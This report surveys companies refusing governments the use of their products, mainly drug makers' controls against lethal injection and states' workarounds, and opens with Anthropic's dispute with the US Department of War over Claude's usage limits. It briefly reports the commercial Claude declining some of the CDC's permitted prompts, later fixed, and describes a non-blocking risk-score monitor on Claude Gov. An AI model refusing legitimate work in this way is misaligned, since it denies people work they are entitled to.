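# Companies that refused governments the use of their products, from execution drugs to military AI

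## What does it mean for a company to refuse a government, and what can each side do?

Governments buy medicines, weapons, telephone service and software from private companies, which can usually choose their customers. Most welcome government business, but occasionally one declines it or sets conditions. Drug makers have kept their products from being used in executions. Apple declined to help investigators bypass its own security. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, had a public dispute with the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) because it would not license Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In this report, a company refuses a government when it declines to sell, sells only on conditions, declines to alter a product, or ends a service.

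### Four forms of refusal

The simplest way for a company to refuse a government is not to sell to it. In June 2020 Microsoft announced that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed the technology. More often the company sells but attaches a use restriction, a condition on what the customer may do with the product. Pfizer, for example, supplies its medicines to hospitals but forbids their resale for lethal injections. A company may also refuse to alter a product it has already made, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted new software to get past the passcode on a dead gunman's iPhone. Finally, a company may withdraw service after the customer has begun to depend on it, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it switched off some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

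The forms of refusal overlap. A conditional sale becomes no sale if the buyer rejects the conditions, which is roughly how Anthropic and the department parted. How much a refusal affects the government depends on what it still needs from the company. A prison uses up its drugs and must reorder. A cloud customer loses the service on the day the provider closes the account. The FBI already had the iPhone and needed only the labour of Apple's engineers. Timing also matters, because a company that stops work halfway through a contract may be in breach of it, while one that hasn't signed a contract has no contractual obligation to the government.

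### How a seller can make a restriction stick

A use restriction has little effect unless the seller can enforce it. Sellers can do this in three ways: through contracts, by controlling distribution, and with technical limits that keep working after the sale.

A contract is the cheapest way for a company to limit how a government uses its product. The buyer promises not to use the product in certain ways, which technology companies usually list in a usage policy. But the seller has to find out about a breach before it can sue or cut off supply, and a military customer can keep its work secret. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's restrictions on the Department of War "a purely contractual limit", which the company could not enforce technologically, and found that the company had no direct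 view of how the department used Claude.

Distribution controls suit a product that reaches the government through middlemen. They are contract terms that bar wholesalers and buyers from passing the product on to named customers or for named uses. Wholesalers have reason to comply because they need a large manufacturer's catalogue to serve their thousands of other customers, whereas a state that wants a drug may have no contract with its maker to break. The controls don't cover stock the state already holds or another manufacturer's version.

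A seller using technical means builds the limit into the product. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene while it is happening. The seller can enforce this kind of limit without a lawsuit or an informant, but it can also block legitimate uses. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version declined some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

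A company that hosts its own service can close a customer's account, but once it hands over a working copy, it has only the contract and whatever it built in beforehand. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, has only a monitor that records risk scores. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. According to the court's undisputed findings, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model, and the department must test and approve a new version before it is installed.

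### The government as customer and as sovereign

A government deals with companies as a customer, which negotiates terms and can buy elsewhere, and as a sovereign, which makes law and can command or punish. American courts have long kept these roles apart, and the classic statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). Horowitz, a New York buyer, had bought surplus silk from the Army's ordnance department. Another government agency, the Railroad Administration, placed an embargo on silk shipments by freight. The silk arrived late, its price fell, and Horowitz lost $10,811.84. The Court assumed the contract was valid but still rejected his claim. Quoting an older ruling on the government's "two characters", it held that the United States, when sued as a contractor, is not liable for its "public and general acts as a sovereign".

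A contract with the government does not protect a company from general laws that make the contract harder to perform. The words "public and general" limit this rule to measures such as an embargo on everyone's silk, as opposed to a measure aimed at one supplier.

A government has great freedom as a customer. *Administrative Discretion in the Award of Federal Contracts*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, concluded that for many contract terms the government "is under no restraint" and may impose the conditions it thinks necessary, such as a clause against employment discrimination. An "any lawful use" clause is a condition of that kind. It lets the government use a product for any purpose the law permits, whatever the seller's own policy says. The government can also stop buying from a company. In the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026, Judge Rita Lin wrote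 that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop using Claude and find another vendor.

A government acting as sovereign needs legal authority for what it does, and the Constitution limits it. When it acts as a buyer, courts give it more latitude over a contractor's speech. In August 2026, Judge Lin had to decide which role the government had been playing when it barred Anthropic from all federal work and told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company. Lin held that these measures went far beyond ending a contract and were an exercise of sovereign power, and that they would also have failed the more lenient test for buyers.

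That boundary is hard to police, though, because a buyer rarely has to explain why it did not buy. In the same order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that the department could enforce its ban on dealing with Anthropic by "quietly declining to enter into future contracts" with companies that ignored it. A government can therefore do much to punish a supplier as a customer, and there may be no order for a judge to review.

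### What a government can do in reply

From the mildest to the harshest, a government has six replies to a refusal.

1. It can accept the terms. The Department of War used Claude Gov from March 2025 with the two disputed restrictions already in the usage policy, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.
2. It can find a substitute supplier, another company able and willing to provide what the first one refused. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, as Michigan Public reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).
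3. It can use a workaround, a way of getting the product or the same result without the company's consent. Some states have had pharmacies mix execution drugs to order, and the FBI got into the iPhone with outside help.
4. It can exclude the company from government contracts, for a time or for good.
5. It can compel supply, which means ordering production or help by law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to put national-defence orders first; during the COVID-19 pandemic, as Fortune recalled in *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises of its five-year existence* (2026), the government used it to make companies produce protective equipment and vaccines. Under the All Writs Act of 1789, courts may order third parties to help carry out their orders.
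6. It can seize the plant. In 1952 President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over and run most of the nation's steel mills. The government argued that this was necessary to avert a national catastrophe, the owners that only Congress could make such a law, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the owners. The quarrel behind that case was over steelworkers' pay. The mills had not refused to sell.

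Governments do not work through this list in order. Where a good substitute exists, the second reply ends most disputes before they become public. Where none exists, a government has a motive to go straight to compulsion. It may even threaten two replies that contradict each other. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might either exclude it as a national security risk or invoke the Defense Production Act because it was essential to national security. Lin later counted that contradiction against the government.

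### Debarment, the ordinary way to exclude a contractor

The US government had a routine procedure for the fourth reply long before the Anthropic dispute. Under Subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (2026), which governs federal purchasing, an agency can debar a contractor, excluding it from new contracts across the executive branch, generally for no more than three years. Agencies may debar only to protect the government's interests and "not for purposes of punishment". They may also suspend a contractor, which excludes it temporarily during an investigation or court case.

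The listed causes are mostly forms of dishonesty or failure: convictions for fraud or bribery, antitrust violations over bids, unpaid federal taxes above $10,000, and a history of bad performance. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee's *Section 873 Report to Congress* for fiscal 2023 described the aim as protecting the government from contractors whose conduct suggests poor performance or a lack of business integrity. The list includes "willful failure to perform" a contract, but not declining to sell. A company that never signs a contract can't fail to perform it, but one that signs without conditions and then withdraws over a use it dislikes exposes itself to that charge. A company that wrote the restriction into the contract at the start can answer that it is keeping to the terms.

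There is also a catch-all clause for "any other cause of so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects the contractor's present responsibility, meaning its fitness to be trusted with public work. An official who wanted to take action against a company only for refusing would probably have to use this clause, and the rule against punishment would then be an obstacle.

In outline, an agency that wants to debar a company sends it a notice giving its reasons and the cause it relies on. The company has 30 days to answer. If its answer raises a genuine dispute about the facts, it may appear with a lawyer, present witnesses and confront the agency's. Without a conviction or civil judgment, the agency must prove the cause by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. These protections are limited because the proposal to debar already stops new awards while the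 company argues its case. However, agencies may let existing contracts continue, and an agency head may make an exception for compelling reasons. Debarment also doesn't restrict the company's private business. Other contractors may not give it government subcontracts above $45,000, except for off-the-shelf goods, but they may otherwise keep trading with it.

The details may change. The law firm Schwabe reported in *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* that officials are making the largest rewrite of the purchasing code in its forty-year history and have already replaced each part with interim text.

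The government took another route against Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national-security systems, and it allows the government to exclude the product from them. Congress did not require the advance notice that usually comes with debarment, presumably, as Lin wrote in March, because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights.

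### Which refusals leave a record

The following sections cover cases in which a company limited or refused something that a government wanted, and in which contracts, court files, official papers or public statements show what each side did next. Most are American, partly because lawsuits in the United States put private correspondence on public dockets. For example, the emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's negotiator are public only because Anthropic sued and the government filed them in court.

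Publicly known cases are a poor sample because both refusal and compliance can go unrecorded. A company that dislikes a tender can decline to bid without leaving any record of why. Compliance is at least as hard to see. A firm that privately drops its objection has no reason to announce it, and telephone companies under secret orders may be legally bound to silence. Even formal exclusions from government contracts are hard to track. The law firm Jenner & Block complained in *Suspension and Debarment FY 2025 by the Numbers* that agencies do not publish clear and timely information about them, so it counted cases from the government's contractor database instead.

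The refusals that become public are probably unusual in other ways. Axios, in *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback*, described compliance as the prevailing corporate strategy and noted that Anthropic's valuation depended on its brand as the "safe" alternative to its rivals. Companies that stand to gain from being seen to refuse are more likely to do so publicly, so the known cases may make refusal look less damaging than it would be for most firms.

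Publicity can also change how a government responds. Lin found that the department had tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for two years, praising its work and granting it a high security clearance, and that the threats began only after the press reported the dispute. If the two sides had kept it private, the department might have changed vendors, and nobody outside would have known about the refusal.

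## How did drug makers keep their products out of execution chambers?

An electrical company faced this problem long before any drug maker did. In the 1880s New York appointed a commission to find a more humane method of execution than hanging. The commission recommended electrocution, and the legislature adopted it in 1888, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015). George Westinghouse, whose company sold alternating current to light American towns, objected to the state using his generators because he did not want the public to associate alternating current with death. Harold Brown, an engineer who campaigned against alternating current with the encouragement of Westinghouse's rival Thomas Edison, obtained secondhand Westinghouse generators for the prisons anyway. William Kemmler, who would become the first person to die in the electric chair, appealed with the help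 of a prominent lawyer, and many people suspected that Westinghouse was paying for it. The Supreme Court rejected Kemmler's challenge in 1890, and the state executed him that August.

Westinghouse had little power to keep its generators out of executions, because a generator lasts for years, its owner can sell it to anyone, and a prison needs only one. Drug makers had more leverage because drugs expire and prisons have to keep buying them. Even so, they spent about a decade politely asking states not to use their drugs in executions before they used that leverage.

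### Three drugs and one American supplier

States began to adopt lethal injection in 1977, and most settled on the same three drugs in the same order. Sodium thiopental, a fast-acting barbiturate, put the prisoner into a coma-like state. A second drug then paralyzed the muscles, including the diaphragm, which stopped the prisoner's breathing. Finally, potassium chloride stopped the heart. By 2008, at least 30 of the 36 states that used lethal injection followed this protocol.

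The three-drug method depended on thiopental to make the prisoner unconscious. A prisoner who was still conscious would suffocate under the second drug and feel severe pain from the third, and the paralysis would hide this from the witnesses. When the Supreme Court upheld the method in *Baze v. Rees* (2008), it accepted that without a proper dose of thiopental the risk of suffering would be "constitutionally unacceptable". States could replace the paralytic fairly easily, because three different drugs could cause the paralysis, but thiopental had only one American manufacturer, Hospira of Illinois. Since states tended to copy one another's procedures, a shortage at Hospira would affect nearly all of them at once.

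The makers had already objected. In December 2001 Abbott Laboratories said it had asked prison departments not to use Pentothal, its brand of thiopental, in executions. The statement appears in *Exposing the myth of the "humane execution"*, a collection of company statements published by Reprieve, a London-based human rights group that campaigns against the death penalty. In March 2010 Hospira also announced that it did not support the drug's use in executions. According to *Death Penalty Drugs*, a 2013 magazine article by the law professor Corinna Lain, Hospira asked and the states did not comply. The company had sold the drug without conditions, so it had no contract term to invoke.

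### Hospira leaves the market

Hospira stopped making thiopental in August 2009. The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016) attributes the halt to a supplier that had stopped producing a crucial ingredient. Hospira planned to resume production in early 2011 at its plant in Liscate, near Milan, which would put the drug under the jurisdiction of a government that opposed the death penalty.

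Reprieve and Hands Off Cain, an Italian association that campaigns against executions, lobbied the Italian government. In December 2010 the Italian parliament ordered the government to make sure that no thiopental from Liscate was used in lethal injections, according to a report that Hands Off Cain reproduced as *Hospira to Stop Making Lethal-Injection Drug*. *Lack of lethal injection drug means Florida must develop new execution procedure* quotes Hospira as saying that Italy wanted it to control the drug "all the way to the ultimate end user". A promise not to sell to prisons would therefore not have been enough.

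Hospira sold mostly to wholesalers. It asked them whether they could keep Pentothal away from prisons, and concluded from their answers that it could not prevent diversion. It refused to promise the Italian authorities that the drug would stay out of prisons, since a single diverted vial could break that promise. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Hospira kills production of death-row drug, Pentothal* (2011) quoted the company as saying "it is not a risk we are prepared to take". The law professor Deborah Denno (2014) found that Italian authorities had threatened legal action if the drug reached American execution chambers. She attributed Hospira's decision to stop making the drug, in January 2011, to its unwillingness to accept that liability.

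Hospira's decision to stop making sodium thiopental went further than campaigners had asked. In Hands Off Cain's *Excellent Decision by Hospira to Cease Production of Sodium Thiopental* (2011), the group's secretary, Sergio D'Elia, said the outcome went far beyond its expectations. He said the group would have settled for sales contracts that limited the drug to medical use and a commitment to keep the Italian product out of prisons. Other companies soon accepted roughly similar terms. Hospira probably had less reason to seek such an arrangement, since hospitals had been replacing thiopental with newer drugs such as propofol and sales were falling.

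Thiopental's withdrawal from the market also hurt patients. The American Society of Anesthesiologists was "extremely troubled" and pointed out that doctors everywhere would lose the drug. Its *ASA Statement on Sodium Thiopental's Removal from the Market* described thiopental as still a first-choice anaesthetic in many cases involving elderly, neurological, cardiovascular and obstetric patients. To keep a drug out of executions without depriving patients of it, a company needed a way to refuse that one use while still selling the drug for all others.

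### Britain and the European Union restrict exports

With no American supply, prison departments looked abroad. One source was Dream Pharma, a small London wholesaler that bought thiopental made in Austria and shipped it to several states. In late November 2010 the British government announced it would restrict exports of the drug to the United States. Vince Cable, the business secretary, said the decision reflected the government's "moral opposition to the death penalty in all circumstances". Britain later extended the restriction to pancuronium bromide, the usual paralytic, and to potassium chloride.

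The German government relied on persuasion, urging drug companies not to export. The three German firms that sold thiopental promised not to supply American prisons, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Europe at origin of chronic US execution dilemma* (2014). The US Secretary of Commerce personally appealed for a shipment but did not get one.

In December 2011 the European Union placed controls on eight drugs, including thiopental and pentobarbital, the barbiturate that US states were then turning to. To export any of them to the United States, a company needs a permit showing that the shipment is not for executions. Unlike a contract with a wholesaler, the controls require the exporter to satisfy an official before the drug leaves. A breach is also an offence under export law, so enforcement does not depend on a manufacturer's willingness to sue. The Commission said openly that the controls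 would contribute to efforts "to abolish the death penalty worldwide".

Export controls cannot stop the sale of a drug that is made and sold inside the United States, as pentobarbital was.

### Lundbeck and pentobarbital

Oklahoma carried out the first execution with pentobarbital in December 2010, and other states followed as their thiopental ran out. The drug treats seizures, and vets use it to put animals down. Lundbeck, a Danish company, was its only supplier for the American market. In January 2011 Lundbeck wrote to Ohio's prison department that using the drug in executions contradicted "everything we are in business to do".

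Lundbeck at first believed it could only object. Its ingredient supplier and manufacturer were both in the United States, so it did not face the supply-chain pressure that had driven out Hospira. Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that "from a legal perspective, we can't control that". The company sent letters to prisons in eleven states. None replied, according to The World's *Europe fights death penalty drugs*, and in the same few weeks Texas and Virginia announced that they would switch to pentobarbital.

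Lundbeck was now under pressure both to keep pentobarbital out of executions and to keep supplying it to patients. The Danish foreign ministry took the matter up through its own contacts, and on 9 June 2011 *The Lancet* published an open letter in which more than 60 doctors called on the chief executive to act. Other doctors had urged the company not to withdraw a medicine their patients needed. On 1 July, Lundbeck announced that it would keep selling pentobarbital but change its distribution system and use end-user clauses, contract terms that limit who may finally receive a product, to keep it from prisons. A few months earlier the company had thought this beyond its power, but it required only new terms of sale and no change in the law.

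Lundbeck sold its rights in pentobarbital to Akorn, an American firm, in December 2011, but the restricted distribution system stayed in place, according to an Associated Press report listed in Death Penalty Information Center's *Statements from drug manufacturers and medical professionals*. Pentobarbital was still reportedly used in all 43 executions in 2012, the year after Lundbeck announced the restriction. Prisons could go on using the stock they held, and Oklahoma became unable to get the drug only later.

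### Propofol, and a threat to hospitals

In May 2012 Missouri announced that it would use propofol, the anaesthetic that had displaced thiopental in hospitals, for executions. Fresenius Kabi, a German health-care company with an American subsidiary, APP, responded in August 2012. It said it would accept no orders for propofol from prison departments and had tightened distribution of the drug. In March 2013 Teva, an Israeli firm, limited sales to customers who agreed to use "best efforts" to keep propofol from prisons. Lain noted that both of the drug's suppliers in the United States were then refusing to provide it for executions.

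Missouri's plan to execute prisoners with propofol put its own hospitals at risk. Surgeons across the country relied on the drug, much of it from Europe, and European export controls would have disrupted ordinary operations. The state's society of anaesthesiologists issued a statement on the plan in September 2013. The next month, before Missouri had executed anyone with propofol, Governor Jay Nixon ordered the prison department to find another drug. A manufacturer has a great deal of leverage over a government that wants its drug for executions when that government's patients also depend on it.

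Each time a state changed its execution drugs, another company faced a similar problem. Florida adopted midazolam, a sedative, in October 2013, and Akorn announced controls on its version in March 2015. When Indiana proposed using an anaesthetic called Brevital in 2014, its maker, Par Pharmaceutical, moved to stop wholesalers from accepting prison orders. In 2015 Mylan learned that a prison department had bought its paralytic, rocuronium bromide, from a wholesaler. Mylan wrote several times asking for assurance that the drug was for patients. When it received no answer, it demanded the drug back and then added restrictions to its distributors' contracts.

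These promises varied in strength. A distributor that promised only its "best efforts" could fail and say that it had tried. Sagent, an American firm, refused prison orders itself but said only that it would ask its distributors to commit to the same. Some restrictions were also broad enough to affect medical care. Hospira, which still sold other drugs, announced in March 2013 that it and its distributors had stopped selling pancuronium bromide, potassium chloride and propofol directly to prison hospitals, where sick prisoners might need them.

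### How Pfizer's controls work

In 2015 Pfizer bought Hospira for $15.23 billion, acquiring several of the execution drugs that states were using. On 13 May 2016 it published a policy on their use in executions that was more detailed than any earlier one.

Pfizer first listed seven drugs that states had used or considered for executions: potassium chloride, propofol, midazolam, hydromorphone, and the paralytics pancuronium bromide, rocuronium bromide and vecuronium bromide. The three paralytics are interchangeable, so listing all of them kept states from simply replacing one with another. Pfizer sold its other products on ordinary terms, which kept the burden on hospitals and wholesalers fairly small.

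Pfizer then restricted sales of the seven drugs to a select group of wholesalers, distributors and direct purchasers. Hospira had abandoned thiopental because it could not trace where its wholesalers' stock went. With fewer buyers, Pfizer has a better chance of finding out which one let a vial reach an execution chamber.

Those buyers agree not to resell the drugs to correctional institutions for use in lethal injections. The restriction covers only that use, so as worded, a prison clinic could still obtain midazolam to treat a patient. This is more precise than banning all sales to prisons, but harder to enforce, because the same vial can be used for either purpose.

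Government buyers must also certify that they will use the drugs only for medically prescribed patient care and not for "any penal purposes". They must promise that the purchase is for their "own use" and that they will not pass the drugs to anyone else. The second promise matters because prison departments had been supplying each other. During the thiopental shortage, Kentucky bought from Georgia, Tennessee shared with Georgia and Arkansas, and California got its supply from Arizona. A state hospital that passed drugs to the prison department would now be breaking a written promise.

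Finally, Pfizer (2016) undertook to monitor distribution of the seven drugs, act on any breach and change the policy when necessary. By November 2017 it had expanded the list to thirteen drugs, adding diazepam, fentanyl and potassium acetate among others. Oklahoma had injected potassium acetate by mistake in a 2015 execution. That month Nebraska gave notice that it would execute a prisoner with a new mixture containing three drugs that Pfizer made. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017) reported that Pfizer had by then written to all 31 states that allowed lethal injection, asking them to return its restricted products for a full refund. Pfizer could only make requests about drugs that a state already held, much as Abbott had in 2001.

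Accounts differ on how much Pfizer's policy mattered. Dyer (2016), in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*, counted Pfizer as the last of 25 manufacturers approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to publicly oppose the use of their drugs in executions. Lain (2026), in *Lethal Injection Then and Now*, held that the policy closed the only remaining legal route to the large companies' drugs. WHYY's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* predicted little immediate effect and noted that Hospira had already prohibited this use. Both views have some support. Hospira's 2013 announcement had named only three drugs, and Pfizer added four, including midazolam, which Florida and Oklahoma had adopted. But by 2016 some states had already found workarounds, such as having pharmacies mix the drugs for them.

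### Who made the companies refuse?

Gibson and Lain (2015) argued in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace* that European governments were the real instigators and used private firms "as their agents". They considered the usual explanation, that companies in the business of healing did not want to kill, to be mostly appearance. Those governments had spent decades trying and failing to end the American death penalty through international law, and controlling the drug supply worked much better.

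Hospira's history fits the theory that pressure from European governments drove the refusals. Abbott and Hospira objected for nine years without any effect, and Hospira stopped making thiopental within weeks of the Italian parliament's order. Lain's own view seems to have changed, since the 2013 article presented Hospira's exit as the company's decision and did not mention Italy. The theory fits Lundbeck less well. Gibson and Lain maintained that the company took a principled stand only after European governments had made their wishes clear, and the Danish foreign ministry was certainly active. But Denmark could not block exports of a drug that Lundbeck made in America, and the EU's export controls came five months after Lundbeck's own controls. Firms outside the EU refused as well. Kayem, an Indian dealer that had sold thiopental to American prisons, gave up the trade in April 2011, citing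 Hindu belief. Pfizer, based in New York, acted even though no European rule applied to its domestic sales.

Justice Samuel Alito blamed activists for the shortage of execution drugs. When the Supreme Court heard *Glossip v. Gross* in April 2015, a case about Oklahoma's use of midazolam, he asked whether judges should countenance "a guerilla war against the death penalty", meaning efforts to stop states from getting drugs that could kill with little pain. Justice Antonin Scalia added that abolitionists had made the better drugs unavailable and now complained about the one that remained. The Marshall Project's *A Death Penalty Case, or Just Bullying?* (2015) reprinted the exchange. Alito's majority opinion that June repeated the charge in milder words. The shortage hurt the prisoners' case, because the Court required them to name an available method that carried less risk of pain, and Oklahoma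 could no longer buy the two drugs they proposed, thiopental and pentobarbital.

In *"Groundhog Day" indeed*, published the day after the ruling, Denno called the majority's account of the shortage extraordinary and unsupported. Denno noted that Hospira's troubles began with a missing ingredient and falling demand, that Italy and Denmark are democracies with their own settled views on the death penalty, and that American courts had separately blocked imports of unapproved thiopental. Denno was right about 2009, and the Court blurred two separate events when it said that someone had "persuaded" Hospira to cease production. For 2011, however, the evidence better supports Alito. Campaigners did press Italy to act, and Hands Off Cain publicly took credit for it. Still, "guerilla war" poorly describes the work of people who wrote letters and lobbied parliaments, since they could not force a company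 or a government to do anything.

A critic of the abolitionists reached a conclusion close to Gibson and Lain's, arguing in SCOTUSblog's *A major setback for the antidemocratic war of attrition* that changes in the drug market had exposed the American death penalty to European pressure.

Besides lobbying, Reprieve told manufacturers where their drugs were going, advised them on distribution controls and published their statements so that others could see which companies had already acted. Its director, Maya Foa, has said she worked with almost every global pharmaceutical company on the subject. Some companies seem to have borrowed wording from one another. In 2013 Hospira wrote that it "makes its products to enhance and save the lives of" its patients. Gland Pharma of India used nearly the same sentence in 2015, and Pfizer used it in 2016. Pfizer may have inherited the wording from Hospira,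 and Gland could have copied it from anyone. Still, a company that wanted to refuse in 2016 could take its reasons and contract terms from others, which Lundbeck could not do in 2011.

In *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate* (2020), the law professor Eric Berger argued that drug companies, investors, doctors, regulators and foreign governments mostly followed their own professional or commercial interests and seldom worked together. He rejected explanations that hold one party responsible. Some groups deliberately kept apart. For example, lawyers for condemned prisoners generally stayed away from the campaign against drug suppliers because they feared alienating the judges who heard their cases.

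Berger's best evidence for a commercial motive is pressure from investors, most clearly on Mylan. In October 2014 a financial firm sold a $70 million holding in Mylan because the company could not guarantee that its drugs would stay out of executions. The firm said its clients would object if they learned of the investment. In November the office of New York State's comptroller, which oversees the state's pension fund, asked Mylan to report on its position and warned that a company linked to a botched execution could face lawsuits. Mylan announced its contract restrictions in October 2015. The immediate reason was the discovery that a prison had bought its rocuronium, but investors had already given the company a financial reason to act. In September 2017 the Dutch office that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies published an assessment of Mylan's controls,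 which Foa, in *Dealing with medicines misuse in execution by lethal injection*, welcomed as setting new standards for the industry.

Berger also suggested that changing public opinion made refusal easier. Support for the death penalty fell below 50 per cent in 2016, the year of Pfizer's announcement, and companies had raised no objection in the 1990s, when support was much higher. This explanation doesn't fit the earlier refusals well. In Gallup polls that Denno cited, support was 80 per cent in 1994 but still 61 per cent in 2011, when Lundbeck acted, and 63 per cent in 2012, when Fresenius Kabi did. Abbott had objected in 2001. If the companies were responding to opinion, it was more likely that of doctors, shareholders and Europeans than of the average American voter.

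The companies' ethical statements help explain why they needed so little persuading once a workable method existed, but they can't explain the timing, because Abbott and Hospira held the same position for years without enforcing it. Most of the companies took no position on capital punishment itself. Roche, which supports a worldwide ban, was an exception, while Zydus said in 2021 that it was neutral on the death penalty but did not want its products used in lethal injections. A manufacturer could therefore refuse without taking sides in American politics, and it lost very little money by doing so. Even if every prison had paid full price, 43 executions a year would have been a trivial market compared with the hospitals that bought the same drugs every day.

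The low cost may also be why the refusals continued after the campaign had won over the established manufacturers. New makers of generic drugs keep entering the market, and each could supply executions until it restricts its sales. Somerset Pharma and X-Gen published objections in 2020, and WG Critical Care published one in 2023. In 2020 the distributor Henry Schein refused to sell drugs to prisons for executions, and Dynalabs, a testing laboratory, issued a policy on testing drugs intended for lethal injection.

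## What did the states do in reply, and did executions fall?

State prison departments responded to the drug makers' controls by buying from obscure dealers, having pharmacies make the drugs, hiding their suppliers by law, misleading wholesalers and eventually adopting methods that need no drugs. Over the same years, executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 11 in 2021, then rose to 47 in 2025, although the large manufacturers had not relaxed their controls.

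### Imports from small dealers

On 26 October 2010 Arizona executed Jeffrey Landrigan with thiopental from Dream Pharma, the London wholesaler run from the back of a driving school. A federal judge had halted the execution because the state would not say where the drug came from. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let it go ahead because nobody had shown that the drug was unsafe.

Britain's export restriction cut off that source within weeks. In March 2011 the Drug Enforcement Administration seized Georgia's supply of imported thiopental because of doubts about how the state had brought it in. Prisoners in Arizona, California and Tennessee sued the FDA for allowing imports of the drug, which it had never approved, and in 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency had to refuse them.

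Some states kept trying to import execution drugs. In 2015 Nebraska paid $54,400 to Harris Pharma, a small dealer in India, for drugs that never arrived. Texas and Arizona also ordered thiopental from India that year, and federal officers stopped both shipments at the airport. Texas sued to get its 1,000 vials, but the FDA formally refused them entry in April 2017. Two years later Justice Department lawyers concluded that the FDA had no authority over drugs meant for executions, though the order from the prisoners' case still bound the agency. The imports failed mainly because federal officials enforced drug law against state officials, and the manufacturers' controls had little to do with it.

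### Pharmacies that mix drugs to order

A compounding pharmacy makes medicine to order, usually for a patient who can't take the standard product. It starts from the raw ingredient instead of a manufacturer's vial, so the manufacturer's distribution controls don't apply. Compounded drugs are not FDA-approved and generally expire sooner. South Dakota executed Eric Robert with compounded pentobarbital in October 2012, and Texas, Missouri and Georgia soon adopted the same method.

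Pharmacies were almost as sensitive to publicity as manufacturers. In October 2013 the owner of Woodlands Compounding Pharmacy, near Houston, wrote to the Texas prison department asking for his pentobarbital back. He said officials had led him to believe his role would stay private, but he was now getting hate mail. Texas kept the drug and executed Michael Yowell with pentobarbital a few days later. In February 2014 a Tulsa pharmacy agreed not to supply Missouri after Michael Taylor, a Missouri prisoner sentenced to death, sued it. Missouri found another supplier and executed Taylor as scheduled.

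States also became more secretive about buying the drugs. Reason's *Trump's Death Penalty Executive Order Aims To Expand Execution* reports that states have paid in cash, which leaves no paper trail, and Missouri had paid its Tulsa pharmacy that way. In March 2015 the American Pharmacists Association discouraged its members from taking part in executions, but it can't forbid them to, and a state needs only one willing pharmacist.

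### Hiding the supplier's name

Publicity could drive away the compounding pharmacies that made execution drugs, so states passed laws to keep suppliers' identities secret. In 2013 Georgia made the identity of anyone who supplies execution drugs a "confidential state secret". Warren Hill, who was due to be executed days after the law took effect, argued that he could not challenge a drug without knowing its origin, and a judge in Atlanta stopped the execution. In May 2014 the Georgia Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to two, partly because suppliers might face harassment and refuse to sell if the public knew who they were. Georgia executed Hill the following January. From 2011 to 2018, thirteen states passed new secrecy laws.

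In November 2026, Tennessee prison officials were still asking a judge not to make them name their drug supplier because the supplier feared harassment, according to TMZ's *Christa Pike* (2026). States have also barred media witnesses from viewing some executions, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Secrecy weakens manufacturers' controls as well as prisoners' lawsuits. Pfizer can cut off a wholesaler that breaks its terms only if it learns which one did. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check a drug's quality. In March 2015 Georgia called off the execution of Kelly Gissendaner because its own staff noticed that the pentobarbital looked cloudy. If they hadn't noticed, neither she nor a court could have found out beforehand. The state executed her that September.

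### Misleading the seller, and three lawsuits

Arkansas scheduled eight executions over eleven days in April 2017 because its midazolam was about to expire. It had bought its paralytic, vecuronium bromide, from McKesson, one of the largest American drug wholesalers. McKesson sued for the drug's return, arguing that the state had obtained it by false pretences. The company said the prison department had ordered the drug under its medical director's licence, as though for patients, and had kept the vials after McKesson refunded the price and asked for them back. At the hearing, a prison official testified that he had ordered by telephone and text message to avoid leaving a paper trail.

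McKesson won twice in the trial courts. The first judge to rule for it, Wendell Griffen, joined a protest against the death penalty on the same day, and the Arkansas Supreme Court threw out his order and took him off all death penalty cases. A second judge, Alice Gray, ruled for the company on 19 April. The Arkansas Supreme Court suspended her order the next day, and the state executed Ledell Lee shortly before midnight. It executed three more men within a week. Courts stopped the other four planned executions for reasons unrelated to McKesson. Two manufacturers, Fresenius Kabi and West-Ward, had told a federal court that the other two drugs seemed to have reached the state in breach of the companies' own controls.

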